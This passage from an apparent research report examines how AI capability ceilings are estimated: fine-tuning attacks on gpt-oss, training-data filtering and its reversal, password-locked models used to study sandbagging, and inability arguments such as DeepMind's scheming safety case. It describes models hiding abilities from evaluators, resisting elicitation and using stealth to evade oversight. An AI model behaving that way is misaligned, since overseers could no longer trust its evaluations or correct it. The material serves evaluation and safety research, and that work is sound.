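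Most of the tests are also harmless substitutes for what an attacker would want to do. The trained model was ahead of o3 on one of the four biology tests, but four tests are too few to establish a general ranking. Even if they were a random sample of all the relevant tasks, the trained model could be ahead on up to 75% of those tasks (a 95% upper limit). Such an extreme result is unlikely, because a model that is better at one biology task is usually better at others. Still, rankings do change between similar tests. When NIST compared gpt-oss with Claude Opus 4, gpt-oss scored slightly higher on the Cybench hacking challenges (49.5% to 46.9%) but much lower on CVE-Bench (42.2% to 66.7%), which tests attacks on known flaws in web applications.

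In biology, o3 may also have had little room to improve before reaching the High level. METR describes it as close to the threshold, and above the expert baselines on three of the four tests then in use. By the time of the study, OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance but did not share them, so outsiders can't tell how much margin remained. There was more room in hacking, where OpenAI judged o3 to be well below High.

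The judgement about o3 also came from capability tests, with their usual limits. If o3's testers missed a method that would have taken it over the threshold, a model that only matches o3's scores may be over it too. Using a stronger model as a ceiling saves a developer from working out what each score implies about harm, but any mistake in the older ceiling carries over to the new one.

OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss rested partly on a different argument, that the model would add little to what other open-weight models already offered. OpenAI didn't fine-tune those other models for harm, so the comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's lead, which errs on the side of caution. But a model that is no more dangerous than its rivals can still be dangerous. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous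 level without any one release standing out.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can also try to keep the facts that a dangerous task requires out of the model's training data. If the model was never trained on those facts, an attacker can't recover them by rewording the request and has to supply them.

OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the pre-training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets to about half their size. To test the effect of this halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut. After the same training not to refuse requests, the two models did about equally well on biology.

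They suggest that attackers may therefore gain little, at least quickly, from training gpt-oss on more biology text. Another explanation is that halving a dataset removes very little knowledge. If a fact appears in ten documents and each has an even chance of being dropped, the chance of losing all ten is 1 in 1,024. The comparison also doesn't measure the effect of the separate filter for hazardous material, which a ceiling would depend on.

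Moonshot noticed that Kimi K3.1 Pro got better at exploiting software flaws as training went on, and traced this to security material in two later stages of training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It removed that material from both stages but kept the general coding tasks. In Moonshot's test, the model gets the source code of software such as the Linux kernel, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It then has three attempts to make the software run code of its choosing.

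| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material removed (released) | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material kept | 90.5% |

The released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3, and even the 9.5-point drop is uncertain. All four scores are multiples of 1/21 (7, 17, 18 and 19), which suggests that the test has 21 tasks or a multiple of 21. If it has 21, the model solved two fewer tasks after the removal. If the two results are treated as separate samples, 19 and 17 successes out of 21 are compatible with anything from a loss of about 32 points to a gain of 13.

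Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid pushing the limits of what open-weight models can do, and it places K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Like OpenAI's comparison with rival open models, this is a claim about relative capability. It also covers only the model as Moonshot trained it, and an attacker could train it on security material again.

### How long the ignorance lasts

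Filtering probably works better on facts than on skills like these. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) suggests that filtering can suppress precise knowledge from a small share of the training documents. Much of hacking ability, by contrast, seems to come with programming skill, which no developer wants to remove.

Researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch, some of them on filtered data. The stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the pre-training documents. On questions about such material, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance when they couldn't compare the possible answers. Filtering did not reduce their general abilities.

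The team then fine-tuned the models on the missing subject. Attackers usually need only a few hundred steps of fine-tuning to undo safeguards that developers add after pre-training. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens.

That large improvement came from a small attack, which took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. At an assumed $4 per processor-hour, it costs less than $150, so the attacker in the gpt-oss study could afford to run it thousands of times. O'Brien and colleagues accept that more steps would cost little, but think a lack of good training material is the more likely obstacle. The collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to obtain. They also say that attacks like theirs give only a lower bound on the worst case.

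*DETER* (2026) reports much faster recovery, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. A filtered model with about one billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens of medical text, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Suppression, which trains the model against the subject during pre-training, raised the requirement to 2.09 million tokens, still just 0.01% of the pre-training data.

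The two studies differ in model size, subject, and what counts as recovery. A model can probably learn to predict medical prose in general long before it knows the specific facts an exam question requires. A certifier who relies on filtering therefore has to test recovery on the dangerous task itself or something close to it, using a model the same size as the one being certified. *DETER* doesn't establish that its trends continue in larger models or for hazardous subjects.

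*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which studies removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, is more optimistic about cost. It argues that a developer could train the missing material back in fairly efficiently, while an adversary would still find this quite expensive. Since the training is the same, that difference must come from their resources, so this bound too applies only to a specified actor.

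The attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions about biological threats from the abstracts of research papers. When they gave the models a passage containing each answer, the filtered models did well. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of harmful topics blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. If the passages are easy to find, the attacker could read them without the model, which limits how much the model helps. But an upper bound based on missing knowledge holds only for attackers who can't supply that knowledge.

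## Testing the elicitation on models whose hidden ability is known

Fine-tuning a model for harm bounds what attackers could do only if the people doing the training get close to the model's best. Evaluators can test their own skill at this much as a shopkeeper tests a scale, by putting a known weight on it. Somebody prepares a model with a hidden ability of known size, gives it to the evaluators without telling them that size, and measures how much of it they bring out:

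share recovered = (score after elicitation − score while hidden) / (true score − score while hidden)

If a model scores 20% while hiding its ability and 60% otherwise, evaluators who raise its score to 50% have recovered three quarters of the gap.

### Locking an ability behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained language models to answer well when a password appears in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't. The experimenters can use the password to measure the true score, while the evaluators work without it. When a model fails an ordinary test, there is no password to check with, so nobody can tell whether the ability is hidden or missing.

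The locked models had about 7 billion parameters. The tasks were programming, mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single correct example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter gives the model much less to learn from than a full solution. Fine-tuning on examples from one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password.

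Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to check answers but no examples. It recovered most of the ability in programming and code criticism. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a weak model that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

Hofstätter and colleagues followed in 2025 with a benchmark called *The Elicitation Game*. They found that prompting and fine-tuning could both recover the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning could recover it on programming tasks, according to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026).

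In experiments like these, the people doing the elicitation know that the model is hiding something. Real evaluators have to work without that knowledge.

### The auditing game

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, the research non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic published the results of a blind test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team of three or four people prepared five models, some password-locked and the rest benign. A blue team of similar size had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which of five sets of tasks. The blue team also had a weaker model, which it knew to be honest, for comparison.

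The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, examining their internal activity and trying different prompts. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models. The table gives the team's final confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
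| Oak | Sandbags on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one of the five models correctly without training and two with it, both worse than the average result of tossing a coin. The rules counted a sandbagger as caught only if the team was at least 90% confident, so the team probably exaggerated some of its confidence figures. Even so, after the first phase it wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed. Under Mahran's theorem, a model could imitate a weaker one too well for behavioural tests to expose it, and Cedar came close to doing so in practice.

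For the most useful training method, the team took one successful answer per set of tasks from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly, and kept the version that scored highest. This raised Cedar above its password-unlocked score every time. The team ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking challenges. When the researchers tried it after the game, knowing what Oak was, one example raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

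Training on one correct example of the task being tested restored full performance in both sandbagging models. Examples of other tasks worked only on Cedar, which underperformed broadly. Training it on one science question, for instance, raised its hacking score by 17 points. The blue team trained Oak on reasoning and programming examples, saw no improvement in hacking, and wrongly lowered its suspicion. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't help with either. An evaluator who wants to rule out a selectively hidden ability therefore needs a correct example of the task that tests it.

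*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can be trained to withstand elicitation by reinforcement learning, but that supervised training on correct examples recovered the hidden ability. OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss relied heavily on reinforcement learning, so its results depend on the assumption that the model was not resisting.

### Why removal was easier than detection

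To detect sandbagging, evaluators have to work out why a model's score was low. A large gain after training may mean that the model was hiding something, but honest models also improve. One example raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, and raised the honest comparison model's score on reasoning tasks by the same amount. Yew was a copy of that honest model, padded to look larger. The blue team found its ordinary mistakes suspicious because they expected a larger model to do better.

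To remove sandbagging, evaluators only need to raise the score. An evaluator worried about misuse has little reason to care whether the extra points come from an ability the model was hiding or one that nobody had managed to bring out. Wrongly suspecting an honest model doesn't matter either, because training it does not harm the estimate. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train on examples of the tasks they are testing, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. Detecting sandbagging is still useful, because a model caught hiding one ability deserves less trust on every other test.

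The higher score needs the same checks as any other lower bound. On tic-tac-toe, one example game raised most models' scores to nearly 100%, but the opponent always played the same moves, so the models could replay the example game. The higher scores therefore don't show that the models had been hiding any skill at tic-tac-toe.

The password raised Oak's hacking score by only 13 points, while training on one example raised it by about 35. The example may have taught Oak something new or brought out an ability that the password hadn't unlocked. Either way, the score with the password was well below what Oak could reach with a little training, so such a score is only a lower bound on a model's capability. A recovery of 100% means that the evaluators matched that lower bound.

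### Follow-up trials in 2026

Fine-tuning has done much worse in some later tests. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on four locked versions of Mistral, an open-weight model. Two had ordinary password locks and two had a tougher kind, with each kind used once on the base model and once on the version trained to follow instructions. The table gives their accuracy after elicitation.

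| Method | Password, base | Password, instruct | Tougher lock, base | Tougher lock, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Training selected attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

Attention heads are components that carry information between different parts of a text. The researchers grouped heads whose activity tends to vary together. They then trained only the heads that lost the most links to the rest of their group when the model underperformed.

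On the ordinary locks, fine-tuning all the weights did far worse than putting five examples in the prompt. This may not conflict with the 2024 results, in which multiple-choice questions needed hundreds of examples, because Niyigaba and colleagues used only small numbers (they mention four and sixteen, among others). The results also varied widely between runs. In a separate experiment, they told the model Qwen3-32B to underperform on school science questions and then fine-tuned it five times. Accuracy averaged 77%, with a reported spread of 32 points either way. An evaluator who fine-tuned the model only once could easily have missed most of what it knew.

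No method in the table was best on all four models. Since capability is a maximum, evaluators should try several methods and keep the highest score, instead of relying on whichever did best in an earlier trial.

Le and colleagues recovered far more by editing the model's internal activity as it ran. They found a signal in that activity that differed between honest and underperforming answers, and set it to its value in the honest answers. On eleven password-locked models, this recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions. It recovered only 44% on another locked model, which Hofstätter and colleagues had built from Gemma-2-9B, and it failed on the tougher type of lock.

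The method needs a sample of the model's honest activity. For the eleven models, the sample came from running them with the password, which a real evaluator wouldn't have. Le and colleagues say that an honest prompt or a few honest examples could be used instead, but an evaluator can't be sure the model was honest in either case.

Their experiments also show why a failed attempt can be misleading. In one small model, they moved the signal gradually from its locked value to its honest one. Accuracy stayed at the locked level for roughly the first half of the move, then rose steeply. An evaluator who stopped just before the rise would have seen no improvement and might have concluded that the model had no hidden ability. Adjusting for the method's average recovery rate would not have corrected this mistake. Suppose a method usually recovers 90% of the gap and raises a model's score from 20%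 to 38%. The true score is then probably about 40%. But if the score stays at 20%, the same calculation gives a true score of 20%, however much the model is hiding.

Le and colleagues say that methods that alter a model's weights or activity give conservative, upper-bound estimates of what it can do. Like any score, one obtained this way is a lower bound on what the altered model can do. It can serve as an estimated ceiling on what someone could achieve by prompting alone if no prompt brings out more than the alterations did. Greenblatt and colleagues' work gives some support for this assumption, but the results on the Mistral models, where a prompt beat fine-tuning by 30 points, show that it can fail.

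### How many recoveries would be enough?

Taylor and colleagues say that their game offers no quantitative guarantees. The zero-failure formula from earlier, applied to models instead of attempts, shows how far it is from offering one. A single correct example worked on two sandbagging models out of two. Even if those two were a random sample of all sandbagging models, the 95% upper limit on the share that the method would miss is

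1 − 0.05^(1/2) = 78%

| Models recovered, with no misses | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 11 | 24% |
| 48 | 6% |
| 59 | just under 5% |

Only Cedar's recovery was blind, and one success still leaves an upper limit of 95% on the failure rate. The two models were also closely related, since the red team made both from Llama-3.3-70B.

Newer collections of test models are larger, but many of their models are closely related. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) uses 48, built from three base models with four kinds of lock. Suppose an elicitation method recovered the hidden ability in all 48. The 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate would be 6% if the models were independent. If only the combination of base model and lock mattered, there would be 12 independent cases and the limit would be 22%.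 If only the base model mattered, there would be three and the limit would be 63%.

More test models would bring these figures down, but they would still apply only to models like the ones tested. A certifier wants to know the miss rate among models that might really be hiding an ability, and nobody can draw a random sample of those.

### Does planted underperformance resemble the real thing?

Niyigaba and colleagues distinguish sandbagging that a developer builds into a model from sandbagging that arises from goals the model has learned. Nearly all the trials above concern the first kind, but their paper cites earlier work that found models deliberately underperforming in controlled settings without being told to.

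There are two reasons to expect planted underperformance to be easier to remove than strategic underperformance. A locked model can follow one simple rule about the password, whereas a model that underperforms strategically might hide an ability in ways that depend on the situation. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained their models to be good at the task before locking them, which may have made the ability unusually easy to recover. To test one version of this concern, they trained very small models from scratch with the lock already in place. These models could still be unlocked, but they needed two to four times as many examples as models locked after training.

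In one respect, though, the auditing game's models may have been harder to catch. They had learned directly when to underperform, so they didn't need to reason about it. A model that has to work out when and how to sandbag may do so in its written reasoning, where evaluators could catch it. But such a model might also notice the elicitation and adapt.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies commercial open-weight models from China, which often refuse or give false answers about political subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models occasionally answer correctly, so they must have some of the knowledge. They are a middle case, since their behaviour comes from the developers' training rather than their own choice, but nobody planted it for an experiment.

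The researchers had GPT-5.2 generate 960 questions and built their test from 90 that a censored model answered especially badly. They also collected more than 1,500 relevant facts from an uncensored model. One Qwen3 model produced 26% of the facts over ten answers to each question. After fine-tuning on general examples of honesty, it produced 73%. Those examples had nothing to do with the censored subjects and couldn't have taught the model the facts, so it must already have known them. No technique got rid of all the false answers.

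Without a password, though, nobody knows what a perfect score would be. The missing 27% could be facts that the method failed to elicit or facts that the model never learned. The 73% is a good lower bound on the model's knowledge, but an evaluator can't use it to work out what share of the hidden knowledge the method recovered.

The study also gives direct evidence that success on models with planted secrets doesn't always carry over to other models. Making the model continue the user's side of the conversation instead of its own had worked in earlier tests on planted secrets, but it made the two main Qwen3 models less honest. Putting examples in the prompt carried over much better, and also worked on three larger Chinese models.

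*Propensities Please* (2026) tests for sandbagging without needing to know a model's true ability. It first gives the model ordinary data-analysis questions. It then repeats only questions the model answered correctly, after telling it that a high score will count as evidence that it could falsify research. The model's earlier answers therefore serve as the answer key. Even an honest model will probably score lower the second time, because one that gets a question right 80% of the time will miss it on one repeat in five. Repeating the questions without the statement about falsifying research would show how much of the decline is due to chance. The comparison also can't detect a model that underperforms in both conditions, and it measures a tendency to sandbag rather than the level of a dangerous ability.

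### When nobody can write a correct example

The most successful method in the auditing game needs at least one correct answer to the task. There may be nobody to supply one if the task is beyond the ability of any person or trusted model.

Examples from a weaker model often recover only part of a hidden ability. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained their locked models on answers from the weaker Llama-7B, the models outperformed Llama-7B but often stayed well below the scores they reached with the password, however many examples they saw. The researchers point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier version of Claude. Jang and colleagues recovered the full ability on programming tasks with examples from a smaller model, but only after selecting the examples that performed well. A weaker model may therefore be good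 enough if evaluators can recognise its best answers.

Evaluators who can recognise a correct answer but not produce one can use reinforcement learning, provided the model sometimes succeeds. In one of Greenblatt and colleagues' methods, the model made 32,000 attempts, 640 in each of 50 rounds. If a model gave a correct answer once in a million attempts and nothing else in the training raised that rate, there would be a 97% chance of seeing no correct answer at all. The training would then have nothing to reward, and evaluators would learn little from its failure about what the model could do.

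Evaluators can also train a model on easier or safer tasks and hope that the effect spreads to the tasks they care about. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics problems of one difficulty unlocked the ability to solve problems of other difficulties. Le and colleagues' method, set up on school science questions, also recovered hidden knowledge of hazardous biology and hacking. However, the method did not carry over between models told to underperform and models trained to do so, and an evaluator may not know which kind of underperformance to expect. Oak showed that a selectively hidden ability can survive training on everything else.

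On open-ended work such as research, evaluators may be unable to write a correct answer or even recognise one reliably. They could train the model on related tasks with checkable answers, but it could do well on those and still underperform on the research. The trials so far can't show how often that would happen, because they used tasks whose answers the experimenters already knew or could check.

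## Arguing from a skill the model lacks

People may be unable to write a correct example of a whole research project or cyberattack, but they can often write one for a skill that the project or attack depends on. If a model lacks that skill even after thorough elicitation, it can't do the larger task either, however good it is at the other parts.

Arguing from a missing skill is the closest counterpart in capability testing to Archimedes' outer polygon. A point beyond any one of that polygon's sides is outside the disk. Here the points are models, the disk is the set of models that can do some harmful act, and each side corresponds to a skill the act requires. A model that lacks one of those skills is outside the disk, whatever else it can do, so testers don't have to try every way of getting it to do the act.

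### What the argument assumes

The argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Every route to the harmful act requires the model to have skill A at a stated level.
2. Under the methods and budget that the claim covers, this model can't reach that level.
3. So, under those methods and that budget, the model can't do the harmful act.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so any doubt has to be about them. The first premise is that the route needs A from the model itself. If the attacker, a search engine or another model can provide A, that premise is false, and the model's lack of A doesn't rule out the route.

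*Safety Cases* (2024) gives a fuller list of what an inability argument must establish. Like Clymer's four steps, it requires suitable proxy tasks and a red team that can match the likely attackers. The model must also fail the tasks after fine-tuning, there must be reason to think fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability, and the model must stay incapable for as long as the claim lasts. The claim is meant to hold even if the developer publishes the weights and removes every restriction.

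### The smallest-step bound

Often a model has some chance of completing a necessary step. Suppose an attack has three necessary steps, and that in any one attempt the model completes them with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.05. The attack succeeds only if all three happen, so every successful attempt is also an attempt in which the third step succeeded. Therefore

chance of success ≤ smallest step probability = 0.05

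This limit needs no assumption about how the steps are related. Multiplying the three numbers gives a lower figure, 0.027, but that is a valid limit only if the steps are independent. In 1,000 attempts, the model would complete the third step about 50 times. If it also completed the first two steps in all 50, it would succeed 50 times, nearly twice the 27 expected from the product. Successes are likely to overlap in this way when some targets are easier than others, because a badly protected network makes every step easier.

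Multiplication does work if each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) express the risk from scheming, where an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, as a product of this kind. They multiply the probability that the system can scheme, the probability that it will if it can, and the probability of an unacceptable outcome if it does. No factor can exceed 1, so the product is at most the smallest factor, and a developer who shows that any one factor is low has bounded the whole risk. Balesni and colleagues think that numbers for these factors would very likely be miscalibrated, and use the formula mainly to organise the argument.

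Three practical details can spoil the bound:

- **Retries.** The 0.05 has to be the chance that the model completes the step at any point in the attempt, with all the tokens and retries that the attempt allows. Testers who stop the model after one try will get a figure that is too low.
- **Repeated attempts.** The bound covers a single attempt, so a campaign of many attempts needs its own limit.
- **Choosing the step afterwards.** If testers calculate a 95% upper limit for each of three steps and report the smallest, the chance that the reported limit is too low can be as high as 15%. They can avoid this by choosing the step before they see the results.

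### Two ways it can fail

A model may be able to do a task without a skill that looks necessary for it. In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) list three skills that a model seems to need to manipulate a company's employees: awareness of its own situation, strategic planning, and theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what other people believe and want. But they point out that a model with excellent theory of mind and poor planning might still manipulate someone in a short conversation. They consider an argument from missing skills generally weaker than a direct test of manipulation, because it also depends on the list covering every way the model could attack.

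When one skill can make up for another, the threshold for each has to be the level an attack would need if the model were as good as possible at everything else. That level may be very low, or even zero for some skills, in which case they aren't prerequisites.

An overlooked route also weakens the smallest-step bound:

chance of success ≤ chance of completing step A + chance of succeeding without A

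If the model has a 0.05 chance of completing A and a 0.10 chance of succeeding by some route that avoids A, its overall chance of success is at most 0.15. More testing of A can reduce only the 0.05. The 0.10 depends on how well people have searched for other routes. The comparison with geometry fails here because people who list attack routes can rely only on their knowledge and imagination.

The argument also fails if the model has the skill. "This model can't do A" is itself an upper bound on capability, and it needs the same thorough elicitation as any other. Arguing from a missing skill therefore replaces one upper bound with another, which helps only if the new one is easier to establish.

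### Why test something easier

Models are often easier to train on simple tasks, because evaluators can write correct examples and the model is more likely to produce correct answers that reinforcement learning can reward.

Testing for a missing skill can take much less work than testing for manipulation directly. As an example standard for direct tests, Dassanayake and colleagues suggest 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. By the formula for unbroken failures, that takes about 4,600 failures in a row per task, and they say that realistic tests of manipulation need human participants. Testers can measure theory of mind with written questions and no participants.

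Failure on an easy task is also better evidence of how far the model is from being dangerous. A model that can't do even the simplest necessary part of an attack probably has further to go than one that fails only at the last step. The scores of zero on OpenAI's simulated networks gave no information about that distance.

However, an easier task isn't always a prerequisite for a harder one. Models have uneven skills, and one that fails a simple exercise because it mishandles a tool might still give useful help with something harder. The argument works only if the easy task is part of the dangerous one or uses a skill that the dangerous one requires.

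Easy prerequisites also stop being useful sooner. They correspond to a polygon drawn well outside the disk. It is easier to be sure that such a polygon contains the disk, but it also contains many harmless models. A developer will therefore have to give up the argument while the model is still some way from being dangerous.

### The 2024 template for cyberattacks

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) showed in *Safety case template for frontier AI* how a developer could write out an inability argument in full. Their example is a claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it isn't capable enough. They break the claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence. They write down the assumptions behind these steps as side-claims, and record "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence.

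The argument goes through four levels.

1. **Objective.** The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. **Risk models.** Each combines an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In the main example, a person with technical skills but no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, and performs as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity.
3. **Proxy tasks.** One set of capture-the-flag challenges tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them. Each has a threshold based on how well people at different skill levels perform.
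4. **Evaluation.** Testers run the model on both sets and argue that they elicited its abilities properly.

Developers must evaluate at least the risk models that require the least sophisticated abilities. If the AI model can't help with these, Goemans and colleagues consider it unlikely to be a serious concern in the others. This applies prerequisite reasoning to whole attacks, and it depends on the assumption that a model that can help with a difficult attack can also help with an easy one.

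The template uses two sets of tasks, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them, and the model has to stay below the threshold on both. Failure to find flaws isn't enough, because an attacker could still use the model to exploit a flaw that somebody else has already published.

The developer also has to deal with attack routes that nobody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues classify every attack as either conventional or novel. They apply the inability argument only to conventional attacks, since nobody can design a test for an unknown one. For novel attacks, they rely on monitoring after release and an emergency plan to take the model offline. These precautions are sensible, but they set no upper bound on what the model can do, and they won't work once the weights are public.

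On elicitation, they say a score could be too low because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the model was sandbagging. They assume, without giving evidence, that these are the only important causes. One of their defeaters is that a state might fine-tune the model on a private collection of software flaws that the testers don't have. As a remedy, they suggest setting thresholds low enough that the model could improve somewhat in the real world and still fall short of a dangerous level.

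Each claim in the template is either true or false, but Goemans and colleagues suggest later versions could assign probabilities to the claims and carry them through the argument. The smallest-step bound is one way to do this without assuming the claims are independent. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have since built a wider library of templates in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, because they found earlier ones covered too few kinds of claim, argument and evidence.

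### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Google DeepMind published its own inability case, arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming when the company used it internally. Barrett and colleagues examined that case in April 2026 in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months and had little contact with DeepMind.

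The case concerns two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and how people are using and watching it, together with the ability to act on that knowledge. The argument runs as follows:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs stealth at the level of the most skilled humans **and** basic situational awareness.
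2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks that level of stealth **or** lacks basic situational awareness.
3. So it can't cause severe harm by scheming.

The argument is valid, because if harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one is safe in this respect. DeepMind supported the first premise, that harm requires both, with threat modelling and published research. It supported the second, that the model lacks at least one, with tests in which the model did poorly.

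The high threshold for stealth comes from a comparison with employees. DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill.

### Objections to the first premise

The reviewers looked for cases in which ordinary oversight had failed to prevent severe harm. Two such cases involved no concealment. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

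Only the CrowdStrike failure meets the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, $1 billion in losses. Both incidents show that a single approved change can do enormous damage before anyone reacts. Because they were accidents, they don't show that anyone could have caused them deliberately without being caught. But a scheming model might only need to make one such change look like an ordinary mistake, which probably takes less than world-class stealth.

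The reviewers also argue that one of the two abilities might be enough for harm. A stealthy model with no situational awareness could find what it needs to know in its prompt, and a model with awareness but little stealth could persuade employees to relax their oversight. They propose showing that the model lacks both abilities, which strengthens the argument but raises the upper bound on risk. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of having the necessary stealth and a 10% chance of having the necessary awareness. The risk is at most 5% if harm needs both abilities, but the limit rises to 15%, the sum of the two, if either could be enough.

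Even then, some routes to harm need neither ability. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, an engineer gives a coding agent too much access, the agent changes some settings, and a colleague approves the change without noticing that it could cause an outage. DeepMind could exclude such accidents by limiting the claim to scheming. Its text mostly kept to that limit, but the headline claim covered all severe harm.

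Another objection is that the rest of the system may supply what the model lacks. The reviewers describe a deployed AI system as 11 components, including memory, tools, access controls and human reviewers, and conclude that DeepMind tested only the model at the centre. Memory could let the system learn about its surroundings over many sessions, and a scaffold could combine actions that each look harmless.

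### Objections to the second premise

The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in deployment. DeepMind acknowledged that the model might have been sandbagging, but the reviewers found no measures to prevent it. This is a serious gap in any argument that a model lacks an ability, and a worse one when the ability is stealth. A model with excellent stealth would be especially good at hiding it, so testers would expect a poor score both from a model with no stealth and from a very stealthy one that is hiding its skill.

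Two missing abilities also do not necessarily give two layers of protection. Suppose each finding has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, both findings are wrong only 1% of the time, but a model that recognises tests could hide both abilities. Without independence, we can conclude only that the chance that both are wrong is at most 10%.

The table lists the main objections and the repairs that the reviewers proposed. The judgements in the last column go beyond the review.

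| Objection | Proposed repair | Is it fatal? |
|---|---|---|
| The headline claim is broader than the argument | Limit the claim to scheming | No, rewording is enough |
| "Severe harm" and the ability levels are vague | Define them | No, though exact levels may be harder to defend |
| One ability may be enough for harm | Show that both are missing | No, but the bound becomes weaker |
| Tools, prompts or memory may supply an ability | Test the whole system, or narrow the claim | No, but the case then covers only that system |
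| Oversight of AI may be weaker than oversight of staff | Require less stealth in the first premise, or show that oversight works | Yes for the published threshold; a lower one could survive |
| The model may hide its abilities | No specific repair | Yes, until testers show that their elicitation works |
| Tests of behaviour can't establish extremely low failure rates | Add other kinds of evidence | Yes for a case that rests on tests alone |

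Lowering the stealth threshold makes the first premise more plausible but the second harder to prove, because testers must then show that the model lacks even modest stealth. If the company relies on better oversight, it is arguing that it would stop the model. That is a control argument, and it no longer sets an upper bound on what the model can do.

The last objection depends on how much certainty a certifier demands. The reviewers say that safety engineers typically require failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. Showing this by testing would take about three billion trials without a failure, by the 3/n shortcut. The reviewers judged DeepMind's case by the standards for a deployment decision, although they couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it for one or had published it as research. As research, the case gave outsiders an unusually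 clear argument to criticize.

### Whether to drop the argument

A few months later, in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to reuse DeepMind's case. They imagined a company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people, and asked whether it could safely let Gemini 2.5 write the robots' software.

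The case transferred badly to RobotCorp because it assumed oversight inside Google, which a customer doesn't get with the model. It also addressed harm on the scale of $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp wanted to avoid any death and any loss above $10 million. The team ended up arguing that the model can't scheme well enough to sabotage the code, that reviewers and automated checks will catch harmful code, and that physical limits on the robots will prevent injuries if harmful code gets through.

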